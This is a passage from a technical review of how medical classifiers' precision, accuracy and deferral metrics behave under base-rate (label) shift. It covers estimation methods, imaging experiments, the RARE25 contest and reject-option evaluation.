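Godau and colleagues suggest taking the new base rate from medical records or epidemiological research. It has to be the rate among the patients the classifier will be used on, not the general population.

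Another source is the flag rate, *f*, which a hospital can observe without knowing any patient's true class. It is the denominator of the precision formula, *f* = π*r* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*). David, in *Your Classifier Is Broken, But It Is Still Useful*, a blog post, solves this for the base rate:

π = (*f* − (1 − *s*)) / (*r* − (1 − *s*)).

In the running example, a clinic with a flag rate of 14% has an estimated base rate of (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The formula can't be used when recall equals the false-positive rate, because the classifier then flags sick and healthy patients equally often.

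In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) trace the idea to a 1966 epidemiology paper and imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in one week of January it flags 5%. They suspect that the true rate is even higher. If recall were 70%, the formula would put the true rate at about 7%. But an X-ray machine that made healthy lungs look cloudy could also raise the flag rate to 5%, and a hospital relying on the formula would then infer an outbreak that did not exist.

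Small errors matter most when the condition is rare. If the classifier's specificity in the new clinic were 92% instead of 90%, the flag rate would be 12.1% and the estimated base rate 2.6%, about half the true value. At a specificity of 88%, the estimate would be 7.4%.

Lipton and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of classes and call it black-box shift estimation. The developers use labeled cases to measure *q*(*c* | *k*), the share of class *k* that the classifier puts in class *c*. The hospital counts the share *f*(*c*) of new patients that it puts in each class. This gives one equation per class,

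*f*(*c*) = Σ π(*k*) *q*(*c* | *k*),

which the hospital solves for the base rates π(*k*). The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. It does need label shift, training examples of every class found among the new patients, and a confusion matrix (the table of true against assigned classes) that is mathematically invertible. A classifier that never calls anyone positive fails the last condition, which can easily happen with a rare disease. Averages of the predicted probabilities may still work in that case. Even with an invertible matrix, *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that the inversion can magnify small errors in it.

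Saerens and colleagues estimate the new base rate from the classifier's probabilities. Their first estimate is the training base rate. They correct each new patient's probability for the current estimate, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. This procedure is a case of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general way of finding the values that make the observed data most likely.

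Suppose that every positive call in the running example has a probability of 0.90 and every negative call 0.10. In a clinic with a flag rate of 14%, EM's estimate of the base rate moves from 50% to 21.2%, 12.4% and 9.2%, and gradually settles at 5%. The flag-rate formula gives the same result, as it should when only two scores are possible. Real scores vary more, and EM can use the extra information.

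Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix calculation on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each class and tested them on sets in which 20% of cases belonged to the rarer class:

| Dataset | True base rate | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

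For a classifier with 90% recall and 90% specificity, estimating the base rate at 31% instead of 20% would raise projected precision from 69% to 80%. The confusion-matrix method may do better than this in practice if the matrix is filled in from held-out cases. Saerens and colleagues used the training cases, on which a network usually makes fewer errors than on new patients. A false-positive rate that is too low makes the estimated base rate too high.

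EM needs good probabilities from the classifier. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) says that the classifier has to be completely calibrated for the estimate to converge to the true base rate. Saerens and colleagues found that EM tolerated some error in practice. On artificial data with a true base rate of 20%, they used small training sets to make the probabilities less accurate. The probabilities were off by as much as 0.20 on average, and EM still estimated a base rate of about 22% to 25%. But when the true base rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% even with good probabilities, and they did not test base rates below 10%, where many screening programs operate.

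Both methods also require label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) illustrates label shift with handwritten digits. The training data contain the digits 0 to 9, the new data contain only 0 and 1, and the same people wrote both. Changes in a hospital seldom fit the assumption this well. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) observes that most if not all of the reported successes of the confusion-matrix method came from controlled experiments in which the researchers created the label shift.

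A hospital can partly check whether the label shift assumption holds. If it does, every classifier should give the same estimate of the base rate, apart from sampling error, so *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) treats clearly different estimates as a sign that the assumption is wrong. The same check works with one classifier at two thresholds. Suppose the first threshold gives an estimated base rate of 5%, and a stricter one has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The flag rate at the stricter threshold should then be 8.75%. If the flag rate is 12% instead, the formula gives a base rate of 9.3%, and the hospital should trust neither estimate.

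It is also worth testing whether the base rate has changed. Lipton and colleagues do this by comparing the classifier's outputs on old and new patients, and Saerens and colleagues by comparing how well the old and new base rates explain the new data. Saerens and colleagues also found that correcting for a change that had not happened lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9% with EM.

### Thresholds and the cost of errors

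With the corrected probabilities in the table above, accuracy rose to 97%, but the classifier missed 17 more sick patients per 1,000 people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

Godau and colleagues recommend a metric called expected cost, which includes this comparison. It assigns a cost to every kind of error and multiplies it by how often the error occurs:

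expected cost = Σ π(*k*) Σ cost(*k*, *c*) *q*(*c* | *k*),

where the sums run over true classes *k* and assigned classes *c*. To predict the cost in a new clinic, they replace the test set's base rates with the clinic's own. With two classes, if one missed case is as bad as *C* false alarms, the formula becomes

expected cost = π(1 − *r*)*C* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*).

When *C* is 1, the formula equals one minus accuracy. It also gives a way to choose between classifiers A and B, which the F1-score did not. At a base rate of 5%, A has the lower cost if a missed case is worse than about nine false alarms, and otherwise B does.

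The best threshold also depends on *C*, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case. If the corrected probabilities are calibrated, the hospital should call a patient positive when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + *C*). That threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad and 0.05 when a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms. A threshold of 0.05 on the corrected probabilities reproduces the classifier's original calls, so a clinic that considers missed cases that serious should keep them.

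Flores and colleagues combine these steps into one measure, prior-adjusted maximum accuracy ("prior" means the base rate). They correct the probabilities, apply the threshold, and calculate accuracy on test cases reweighted to the new base rate. In the bell-curve example above, this accuracy is 97%. A second version, prior-adjusted maximum net benefit, accounts for the relative harm of the two kinds of error by counting a correctly cleared healthy patient as 1/*C* of a correctly detected sick one.

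Both versions need a single known base rate. When a hospital can give only a range, Flores and colleagues average the net benefit over all base rates between a lower and an upper bound. These bounds might come from experts, surveys or earlier estimates. They spread the weight evenly over the log odds of the base rate, because prevalence can differ tenfold or more between populations. For a range of 1% to 20%, half the weight falls below 4.8%. A closed formula gives the average without repeating the calculation at each base rate.

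A bounded range of base rates also makes the calibration requirement easier to meet. If the errors are equally bad and the classifier was trained on balanced data, base rates from 1% to 20% correspond to thresholds between 0.99 and 0.80 on the original probabilities. Calibration outside that band does not affect any decision. The AUROC can also be read as an average of accuracy over many base rates, but Flores and colleagues object that the classifier's own scores determine how much weight each base rate gets, so the weighting differs between classifiers.

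A test of the approach used predictions of death in intensive care. The model had a noticeably higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but its probabilities for African American patients were badly miscalibrated. At equal death rates, the model was consistently less accurate for African American patients. The sample was too small to generalize from, since only about a tenth of the patients were African American and about a tenth of all patients died.

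### Estimating precision and recall without labels

Some researchers try to estimate a classifier's performance from its confidence on unlabeled patients. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average probability among patients called positive should equal precision. Without calibration, the estimate can be far off. For example, the balanced-data classifier whose positive calls all have a probability of 0.90 would appear to have 90% precision in a clinic where its true precision is 32%.

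*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and several improvements on chest X-rays. One improvement uses labeled validation cases to set a confidence cutoff so that the share of positive calls above it equals the precision measured on those cases. It then estimates precision for new patients as the share of their positive calls above the same cutoff. A second cutoff does the same for negative calls, and together they give estimates of all four confusion-matrix counts.

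This method was the most reliable overall when they trained classifiers on one of three public X-ray collections and applied them to the other two. Then they changed only the base rate, drawing samples of 1,000 images in which between 5% and 95% showed fluid around the lungs. At the original base rate of 38%, the estimates were very close to the true values. As the base rate moved away from 38%, all the methods became less accurate, especially for precision and other metrics that depend on it. Simpler methods estimated recall well, but recall doesn't change under label shift, so the old value would have been just as accurate.

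In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate confidence separately for each class and combine several methods. They tested their tool, MOVAL, on two sets of everyday photographs and on skin lesions from seven institutions that had not supplied training data. On average, its estimates were off by 3.1 percentage points for accuracy, 15.8 for recall and 24.1 for precision. The tasks had 7 to 100 classes, so the errors might be larger or smaller for a two-class tool. An error of 24 points could make a true precision of 32% look like 8% or 56%.

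Most of those tests changed the images and left the base rates alone. In one test of a severe base-rate shift, the new data contained only the two rarest of the ten training classes. Calibrating each class separately reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still large. Li and colleagues advise treating MOVAL's precision estimate as "indicative only" if the base rate has changed or positive cases are extremely rare. A hospital that knows its new base rate and has reason to assume label shift can probably estimate precision better by calculating it from that base rate and the old recall and specificity.

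### How uncertainty grows

A projection is only as exact as the numbers that go into it. In the running example, the specificity of 90% came from 450 correct calls on 500 healthy patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 92%, and the interval for recall is the same. The effects on projected precision at a base rate of 5% are very different:

| What is uncertain | Range | Projected precision |
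|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87% to 92% | 31% to 33% |
| Specificity | 87% to 92% | 27% to 38% |
| New base rate | 3% to 7% | 22% to 40% |
| All three | As above | 17% to 48% |

Specificity matters much more than recall because 95% of the patients are healthy. The range in the last row is wider than a 95% interval would be because one end combines all the worst values and the other combines all the best. Zhong and colleagues plan study size the same way, repeating their calculation over a grid of plausible values that includes the extremes.

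Precision can be even harder to project for a classifier with fewer false alarms. If the classifier had wrongly flagged only 5 of the 500 healthy patients, its specificity would be 99% and its projected precision 83%, but uncertainty in specificity alone would give that precision a range of 67% to 92%. Testing more healthy patients reduces this uncertainty. In the running example, testing 5,000 instead of 500 would narrow the range for precision from 27–38% to about 30–34%.

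Estimating the base rate from the flag rate makes projected precision even more uncertain, because the calculation then uses the same uncertain specificity twice. With a flag rate of 14% and a specificity between 87% and 92%, the estimated base rate is between 1.4% and 7.7%, and projected precision is between 9% and 49%. A reliable outside figure for the base rate would narrow the precision range back to 27–38%.

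These ranges cover only sampling error and assume that label shift holds. A hospital can check precision without that assumption by finding out the true diagnosis of some of the patients the classifier flags. If 32 of 100 flagged patients turned out to be sick, the 95% interval for precision would be about 24% to 42%. That range is wider than the projected one, but it would be valid even if recall and specificity had changed in the new clinic.

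## Controlled experiments: the same classifier tested at different base rates

Researchers can check the formulas for label shift by drawing test sets with different shares of sick patients from one pool of labeled cases. The classifier and the kinds of cases stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the base rate or from chance. Godau and colleagues did this for 30 medical imaging tasks, and the organizers of RARE25 did it for eleven classifiers competing on one task.

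### Thirty imaging tasks

Godau and colleagues used public collections of X-rays, MRI scans, microscope images, photographs of the retina and several kinds of endoscopy images. Their 30 tasks had between 1,200 and 121,583 images each. Twenty-four had two classes, and the other six had up to eight.

Half of each task's images were used to train a neural network, and a tenth to validate and recalibrate it. Another tenth became the development test set, in which all classes were equally common. The remaining 30% represented a future hospital's patients and were used to create deployment sets with imbalance ratios (the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest) from 1 to 10, in steps of 0.5. With two classes, a ratio of 1 means a base rate of 50%, and a ratio of 10 means that one class has 91% of the images and the other 9%.

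They then compared each network's score on the development test set with its score on the deployment sets. The network always chose the class with the highest predicted probability, which for two classes means a threshold of 0.5. These were the largest differences among the 30 tasks at a ratio of 10:

| Metric | Original probabilities | Recalibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
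| F1-score | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| MCC | 0.32 | 0.27 |

These gaps are worst cases, but they are large. With a gap of 0.46, a network with an F1-score of 0.85 in the developers' report could have a score of 0.39 in the hospital. Balanced accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, as expected from theory.

### Why recalibration can widen the accuracy gap

Recalibrating the probabilities for the new base rates more than doubled the largest gap in accuracy. Godau and colleagues do not explain this, but the running example suggests a reason. Suppose again that its log odds follow two bell curves of equal width, and that one patient in eleven is sick, which is an imbalance ratio of 10. After recalibration the classifier needs stronger evidence to call someone positive, so recall falls from 90% to 65% and specificity rises from 90% to 98.5%. Its scores on the two kinds of test set are then:

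| | Balanced test set | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Accuracy, recalibrated | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| F1-score, original | 0.900 | 0.621 |
| F1-score, recalibrated | 0.780 | 0.723 |
| MCC, original | 0.800 | 0.608 |
| MCC, recalibrated | 0.674 | 0.704 |

Recalibration makes the classifier more accurate at the hospital, where healthy patients are common, but less accurate on the balanced set, where half the patients are sick. The accuracy gap therefore grows from zero to 0.14. The gaps in F1-score and MCC shrink, as they did in the experiment.

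For two classes, the size of the accuracy gap at a ratio of 10 is

(10/11 − 1/2) × (recall of the larger class − recall of the smaller class).

The first factor is 0.41, so the gap can reach 0.41 only if the network puts nearly every image in the larger class. A network that had learned nothing would do this after recalibration, and its accuracy would be 91% on the deployment set and 50% on the balanced one. If the largest gap came from a two-class task, the network that produced it could probably barely distinguish the two classes. The largest gap without recalibration, 0.18, would require the two recalls to differ by 44 percentage points.

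The hospital's accuracy is still predictable from the balanced test set. Reweighting the recalibrated results to one sick patient in eleven gives 95.5%, the value in the table. Godau and colleagues did the equivalent with expected cost, and the predictions stayed reliable at every ratio. The predictions were also reliable when the researchers added random errors to the base rates.

### Thresholds chosen on development data

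For the 24 two-class tasks, Godau and colleagues also looked for the threshold that would have given the best score on each deployment set. They compared that score with the scores from two thresholds a developer might actually use: 0.5 and the one that worked best on the development test set.

The threshold tuned on development data stopped being the best one as the base rates of the development and test data diverged. In the running example, the threshold with the highest F1-score on a balanced test set gives an F1-score of 0.90 there but only 0.60 at a ratio of 10. A better threshold would give 0.74 at that ratio.

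With recalibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 gave the best or nearly the best accuracy at every ratio. The experiment weighted all errors equally, and expected cost was on average 25% lower than with the original probabilities, which means a quarter fewer errors. But 0.5 was not the best threshold for the F1-score or the MCC, so even perfect calibration does not make one threshold best for every metric.

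Fewer total errors may not be an improvement for patients. In the running example, with 1,000 patients of whom one in eleven is sick, recalibrating the classifier reduces false alarms from 91 to 13 but raises missed cases from 9 to 32.

The probabilities also became less reliable as the ratio increased. Temperature scaling did not fix this, but the full recalibration kept the calibration error close to zero up to a ratio of 10.

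All of this assumes that the hospital knows its base rates at least roughly. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), an extended version of the study, covers the case where it does not, and reports that the rates can be estimated accurately and reliably from data. Its public code also includes a comparison with retraining, in which the researchers retrained every network for each of the 19 ratios, once with the exact base rates and once with estimated ones. Including repeats with other random starting points and other divisions of the images, this came to 1,470 additional training runs.

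The repeats make it less likely that the results depend on one lucky split of the data. The success in estimating base rates is less surprising, because the researchers created the label shift that such estimates require. Their imbalance ratios also stop at 10, so the rarer class in a two-class task never falls below 9%, while many screening programs look for conditions that affect fewer than 1% of people.

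### RARE25: one abnormal image per hundred

RARE25, a contest on detecting early cancerous growth (neoplasia) in Barrett's esophagus, tested classifiers at base rates as low as about 1%. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted classifiers, which the organizers ran on 3,232 images with neoplasia and 23,176 without. Jaspers and colleagues reported the results in April 2026.

RARE25's main score was precision at 90% recall for abnormal images. Under the rules in its *Task & Evaluation*, the organizers kept every normal image and randomly drew one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and used the median score. In the final test, each draw contained about 232 abnormal images.

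The winning team came from the German Cancer Research Center. The precision formula accounts for almost all of its drop from 0.320 on the full test set to 0.035 at the ratio of 1 to 100. Finding 90% of 3,232 abnormal images gives about 2,909 true positives. For these to make up 32% of all positive calls, there must be about 6,180 false positives, which is a false-positive rate of 6,180 / 23,176, or 0.267. At one abnormal image per 100 normal ones, the formula then predicts

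precision = 0.9 / (0.9 + 100 × 0.267) = 0.033.

The measured value is slightly higher. One likely reason is that the organizers reset the threshold for each draw, and with 232 abnormal images the threshold depends on the 23 or so with the lowest scores.

A precision of 0.035 means about 28 false alarms for every correct alarm, compared with about two on the full test set, where precision was 0.320. Jaspers and colleagues describe the full set as low-prevalence, even though 12% of it is abnormal, so a doctor who saw only the 0.320 would expect about nine times the precision that the organizers measured at the realistic ratio.

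The winner's AUROC on the full set was 0.920, but none of the eleven classifiers reached a precision of 4% at the realistic ratio. In RARE26's *Overview & Goals* for the 2026 contest, the organizers point out that classifiers with a high AUROC could still do badly on the main score.

RARE26's *Task & Evaluation* keeps the same score for 2026 and explains it with an example of 1,000 images, of which 10 are abnormal. One model finds nine of the ten but also flags 90 normal images, so its precision is 9%. Another finds nine and flags only 20 normal images, so its precision is 31%. Accuracy also distinguishes the two models, at 90.9% and 97.9%, although the organizers say it would not. A program that flags nothing would have a higher accuracy than either, at 99%.

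Precision also depends heavily on the recall that a contest or hospital requires. The University of York team had to lower its threshold to 0.0078 to raise recall from 66% to 90% on the images it had set aside, and precision fell from 78% to 9% although the base rate stayed the same. A hospital that needed 90% recall could therefore learn little from a published precision of 78%.

The organizers could set each threshold at exactly 90% recall because they knew which test images were abnormal. A hospital has to choose its threshold before it knows the diagnoses, so its recall may be higher or lower than 90%. RARE25 compared how well the classifiers ranked images, but did not test whether a threshold chosen in advance would still catch 90% of neoplasia.

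The winning team recalibrated for the expected ratio of 1 to 100, but this probably did not help it win, because the contest score depends only on the order of the images, and recalibrating the final probabilities does not change that order.

### How the rankings changed

When recall is fixed at 90%, the classifier with the lowest false-positive rate has the highest precision at every base rate. The German team's classifier therefore had the highest precision on both the full test set and the resampled ones. Resampling made the precision figures realistic but was not needed to find the winner.

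The AUPRC ranking did change. On the full set the German team had the highest value, 0.822. At 1 to 100 the leader was a team from the University of Tokyo, with a median of 0.532. Here is how often each team ranked first in the 1,000 draws at that ratio:

| Team | Precision at 90% recall | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMSY (German Cancer Research Center) | 60.0% | 60.4% | Under 1% |
| UT (University of Tokyo) | 30.0% | 33.5% | 58.0% |
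| Jmees-inc (Japan) | 6.9% | 3.1% | Under 1% |
| MEDAI (South Korea) | Under 4% | Under 4% | 40.2% |

The reversal suggests that the German and Tokyo ROC curves cross. As abnormal images become rarer, each normal image near the top of the ranking lowers precision more. The Tokyo classifier probably ranked fewer normal images near the top, and the German one was better at finding the last few abnormal images needed for 90% recall. A clinic that wanted only a few very reliable alarms, and accepted missing more neoplasia, might therefore prefer the Tokyo classifier.

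The two teams' AUROCs differed by only about 0.3% in the resampled tests, but the German team's precision at 90% recall was 17% higher. This corresponds to only a small drop in the false-positive rate, from roughly 29% to 25%, and the Tokyo team still came first in three of the ten draws. RARE26's *RARE25 Challenge Results* ranks the German team first, Tokyo second and Jmees-inc third, and concludes that false positives still limit the use of even strong models in screening.

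The draws may also understate how uncertain the order is, because they varied only the abnormal images and sampled by image instead of by patient. If several images came from one patient, the test set contained less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### What subsampling cannot test

Drawing images at random, as in RARE25 and the experiments of Godau and colleagues, guarantees label shift, just as reweighting does. Recall and specificity at a fixed threshold could therefore change only by chance. The experiments show how large the other changes can be with real neural networks and how well recalibration works on them. They provide no evidence that recall and specificity will be the same in another hospital, so Godau and colleagues end their recommended procedure with a test on data from the new hospital.

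*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) recalculates the precision of a program's biopsy recommendations for different assumed shares of malignant nodules. Precision is 29.3% if 5% of nodules are malignant and 94.8% if 70% are. Both figures are calculated from the same likelihood ratio, about 7.9. The researchers warn that such figures do not establish how the program would perform with a different mix of cases.

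In the RARE25 examples that Jaspers and colleagues published, every classifier detected the advanced growths, but most performed poorly on the very subtle ones. A clinic whose patients mostly had subtle growths would therefore get lower recall at the same threshold, even if its base rate were exactly 1 in 100.

The contest also allows a rough comparison between a change in base rate and a change of hospital. AJLG_ETRI, a South Korean team, cross-validated its classifier on the training collection. Precision at 90% recall averaged 25%, with about 19 normal images for each abnormal one. Adjusting to 100 normal images per abnormal one lowers that precision to 5.9%, but no team reached 4% on the organizers' test images. The base rate seems to explain most of this team's drop. The training images came from two Dutch centers and the validation and test images from twelve, and some training images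 had compression artifacts that the test images lacked. Chance may also have contributed, because each held-out part contained only about 32 abnormal images.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* tested its non-medical detector, which looks for sudden price moves, on three real sets of calendar dates instead of subsampling one set. Precision dropped to 18.3%, and recall fell from 90% on the first set to 68% and 66% on the others. Random subsampling of one set would not have produced that change in recall.

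Comparisons between real hospitals include such changes but make their causes harder to identify. In *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (2022), Ma, Chen and colleagues trained a network to sort CT scans from one hospital into five stages of liver scarring. They then tested it at two other hospitals where the stages occurred in different proportions. Its score on the Obuchowski index, which extends the AUROC to several ordered classes, fell by 12.9% at one and 27.5% at the other.

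They attribute the drop to label shift for two reasons. A program that outlined the liver on the scans worked about equally well at all three hospitals, and the network did better at the first outside hospital when they resampled the training images to resemble that hospital's mix of stages.

Neither reason is conclusive. Ma and colleagues describe the Obuchowski index as unbiased when the mix of classes changes, so a pure label shift should have left an unchanged network's score about the same. The drop suggests that the scans or the patients within each stage also differed. Chance may have played a part too, since the outside hospitals contributed only 99 and 50 cases. A program can outline a liver correctly even if the signs of scarring look different. Resampling the training images produces a new network, so the improvement shows that the training mix matters but does not show that it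 caused the whole drop.

As a remedy, the researchers trained several classifiers, each for a population in which a different stage dominates, and combined them using unlabeled scans from the new hospital. They chose the combination whose answers changed least when they slightly altered each scan. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 61.0% at the first outside hospital and from 40.7% to 50.7% at the second. The ten-point gain at the second hospital corresponds to five patients.

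## Classifiers that defer: reading precision, recall and acceptance ratio together

In the experiments above, the classifiers had to classify every case. When a classifier can instead pass cases to a clinician (a reject option), researchers usually calculate its precision and recall only from the cases it accepted. Those figures can be high even if the classifier deferred most of the sick patients.

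### When to defer

C. K. Chow worked out the best deferral rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević explain in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) that the rule requires each patient's class probabilities and a measure of how bad a deferral is compared with an error. If a deferral is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. With two classes, it calls a patient positive if the probability of being positive is above 0.9, calls the patient negative if that probability is below 0.1, and defers otherwise.

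In medicine, a missed case and a false alarm are rarely equally bad. Suppose again that one missed case is as bad as *C* false alarms, and that one deferral is as bad as *D* false alarms. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is *pC* for clearing, 1 − *p* for flagging and *D* for deferring. The classifier should therefore clear patients with *p* below *D*/*C* and flag those with *p* above 1 − *D*. If *C* is 19 and *D* is 0.2, it clears patients below about 1%, flags those above 80% and defers the rest.

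A hospital that can't assign a numerical weight to each kind of error can instead limit how often each kind occurs. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study how to defer as few patients as possible while keeping the error rate in each class below its limit. Without deferral, there may be no threshold that satisfies both limits.

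A limit on the error rate can count errors as a share of all patients in a class or only of those the classifier accepts. Kalan and colleagues use the first definition, and Hanczar and Dougherty's 2008 method uses the second. If a classifier accepts 60 of 100 sick patients and calls three of them healthy, its error rate is 3% by the first definition and 5% by the second. A classifier can meet a limit of the first kind just by deferring more sick patients.

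Either limit is harder to guarantee for rare conditions. In Kalan and colleagues' main result, the error rate in a class may exceed its limit by a margin that shrinks with more training cases from that class. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many cases.

### Acceptance ratios for each class

Let *a*₁ be the share of sick patients whom the classifier accepts and *a*₀ the share of healthy patients. In this section, *r* and *s* stand for recall and specificity on accepted cases only. The overall acceptance ratio is

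*A* = π*a*₁ + (1 − π)*a*₀.

Sick patients whom the classifier accepts make up π*a*₁ of all patients, so

base rate among accepted cases = π*a*₁ / *A*

precision on accepted cases = π*a*₁*r* / (π*a*₁*r* + (1 − π)*a*₀(1 − *s*)).

This is the earlier precision formula with the base rate among accepted cases in place of π. In odds, deferral adds one factor:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × *a*₁ / *a*₀ × *r* / (1 − *s*).

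If a classifier defers sick patients more often than healthy ones, *a*₁ / *a*₀ is below 1 and precision is lower than an estimate that uses *r* and *s* but ignores this ratio.

Like recall and specificity, *a*₁ and *a*₀ stay the same under label shift if the thresholds are fixed. All four can change if the system defers a fixed percentage of patients, such as the least certain 20%, because the cutoff then depends on the mix of patients.

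For example, suppose a classifier accepts 60% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 97% on the cases it accepts. These are its results for 20,000 patients at two base rates:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients: found / missed / deferred | 5,700 / 300 / 4,000 | 570 / 30 / 400 |
| Healthy patients: cleared / flagged / deferred | 8,730 / 270 / 1,000 | 16,587 / 513 / 1,900 |
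| Overall acceptance ratio | 75% | 88.5% |
| Base rate among accepted cases | 40% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| Precision on accepted cases | 95.5% | 52.6% |
| Negative predictive value on accepted cases | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall on accepted cases | 95% | 95% |
| Share of all sick patients the classifier finds | 57% | 57% |

At the lower base rate, almost half of the classifier's positive calls are false, up from fewer than one in twenty. A hospital that tracked only acceptance and accuracy would think the classifier had improved, because it answers more cases itself and gets a slightly larger share of them right.

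With a recall of 95%, a specificity of 97% and a base rate of 5%, the ordinary precision formula gives a precision of 62.5%. That is ten points too high, because only 3.4% of the accepted patients are sick.

The mix of patients deferred to clinicians changes too. At a base rate of 50%, four in five deferred patients are sick, compared with about one in six at a base rate of 5%.

### What each figure hides

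Of every 100 sick patients, the classifier finds 57, wrongly clears 3 and defers 40. Its recall is 95% on accepted cases, which exclude the deferred patients. Over all cases, counting only its own calls, its recall is *a*₁*r*, or 57%.

The number of sick patients the hospital finds also depends on the clinicians. If they correctly diagnose a share *h* of the deferred sick patients, the combined recall is *a*₁*r* + (1 − *a*₁)*h*. That gives 97% if the clinicians find all of the deferred sick patients and 89% if they find 80% of them. Their usual recall may overestimate *h*, since the deferred cases are probably harder than average.

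Recall over all cases can mislead in the other direction. A classifier that defers nobody and wrongly clears 43 of every 100 sick patients also has a recall of 57%, but it is far more dangerous than one that wrongly clears three and defers 40.

High precision may only mean that the classifier is very selective. If it flagged only one patient, who had obvious disease, its precision would be 100% no matter how many other patients were sick.

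When sick patients are rare, the overall acceptance ratio depends little on how many of them the classifier defers. In the example with a base rate of 5%, the ratio would be 85.5% if the classifier deferred every sick patient and 90.5% if it deferred none. The ratio is also a poor measure of workload, because someone has to follow up the positive calls as well as the deferrals. At 5%, those add up to 3,383 patients, or 17% of the total, although the classifier defers only 11.5%.

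Accuracy on accepted cases does not reveal needless deferrals, so Condessa and colleagues proposed two more measures. Suppose a classifier would get 90 of 100 cases right if it answered them all. One deferral rule rejects only the ten errors, and another also rejects 40 correct answers. Both rules are 100% accurate on accepted cases. "Classification quality" counts accepted correct answers plus rejected errors, as a share of all cases. It is 100% for the first rule and 60% for the second. "Rejection quality" compares the ratio of errors to correct answers among rejected cases with the same ratio among all cases. Both measures combine the classes, so they don't show whether the needlessly deferred patients were sick or healthy.

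*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which requires both precision and recall among accepted cases to reach a chosen level, such as 95%, for every class. The classifier in the example passes at a base rate of 50% but fails at 5%, because its precision for the positive class is too low. The test sets no minimum acceptance ratio, so a classifier that defers nearly all sick patients could still pass.

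### Reject curves and newer measures

A common way to evaluate deferral is to plot accuracy on accepted cases against the share of cases accepted. Fischer and Wollstadt (2023) argued in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* that these accuracy-reject curves are unsuitable for imbalanced data, and proposed similar curves for precision and recall.

They tested the curves on 147 patients with adrenal tumors, 45 of them malignant, using steroid measurements from urine. As they raised the certainty threshold and accepted fewer patients, accuracy rose but precision and recall fell. This can happen if the classifier is most certain about benign tumors. Suppose it accepts 50 patients. It classifies all 48 with benign tumors correctly but misses one of the two with cancer. Its accuracy is 98%, but its recall for cancer is 50%.

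The curves for accuracy and precision were similar as long as the classifier accepted at least 80% of patients. The low-acceptance end of the curves is uncertain because each test portion had only about 15 patients, four or five of them with cancer. Recall-reject curves also use accepted cases only, and their horizontal axis shows the share of all patients accepted, so a curve can reach 100% recall even where the classifier defers most cancers.

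Clinical studies have also reported results this way. In *A Deep Bayesian Neural Network for Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification with Rejection*, Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022) sorted heart recordings into nine classes and measured uncertainty by running the network fifty times, as Hao and colleagues did for prostate scans. The macro-F1 was 0.66 when the network answered every case and 0.87 when it answered only the 45% of cases it was most certain about.

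That is a large improvement, but it may not apply equally to all nine classes. By one of Zhang and colleagues' measures, average uncertainty was 0.82 for recordings with premature atrial contractions and 0.31 for those with right bundle branch block. A single threshold probably deferred far more of the recordings with premature atrial contractions. The paper gives one "accepting ratio" for all classes together, so readers can't tell how many recordings from each class were left for the cardiologist.

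*Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) also reports macro-F1 together with an overall acceptance rate. Its threshold minimizes a function that combines performance, confidence and the rejection rate, using weights the researchers set.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends dividing the number of accepted answers that are wrong, which it calls silent failures, by all cases rather than by accepted cases only. If a system accepts ten of 1,000 cases and gets one wrong, its error rate is 10% by the usual calculation and 0.1% by this one, so one confident error has less influence on the curve. The summary score depends on the classifier's accuracy and on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a base-rate shift can change it.

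Deferral can also make results worse. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to recognize 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays, and deferred the patients with the most uncertain predictions. Their main model, MedFuse, had an average AUROC of 0.739 with no deferral, but 0.705 when averaged over a range of deferral thresholds. The AUPRC fell from 0.449 to 0.396.

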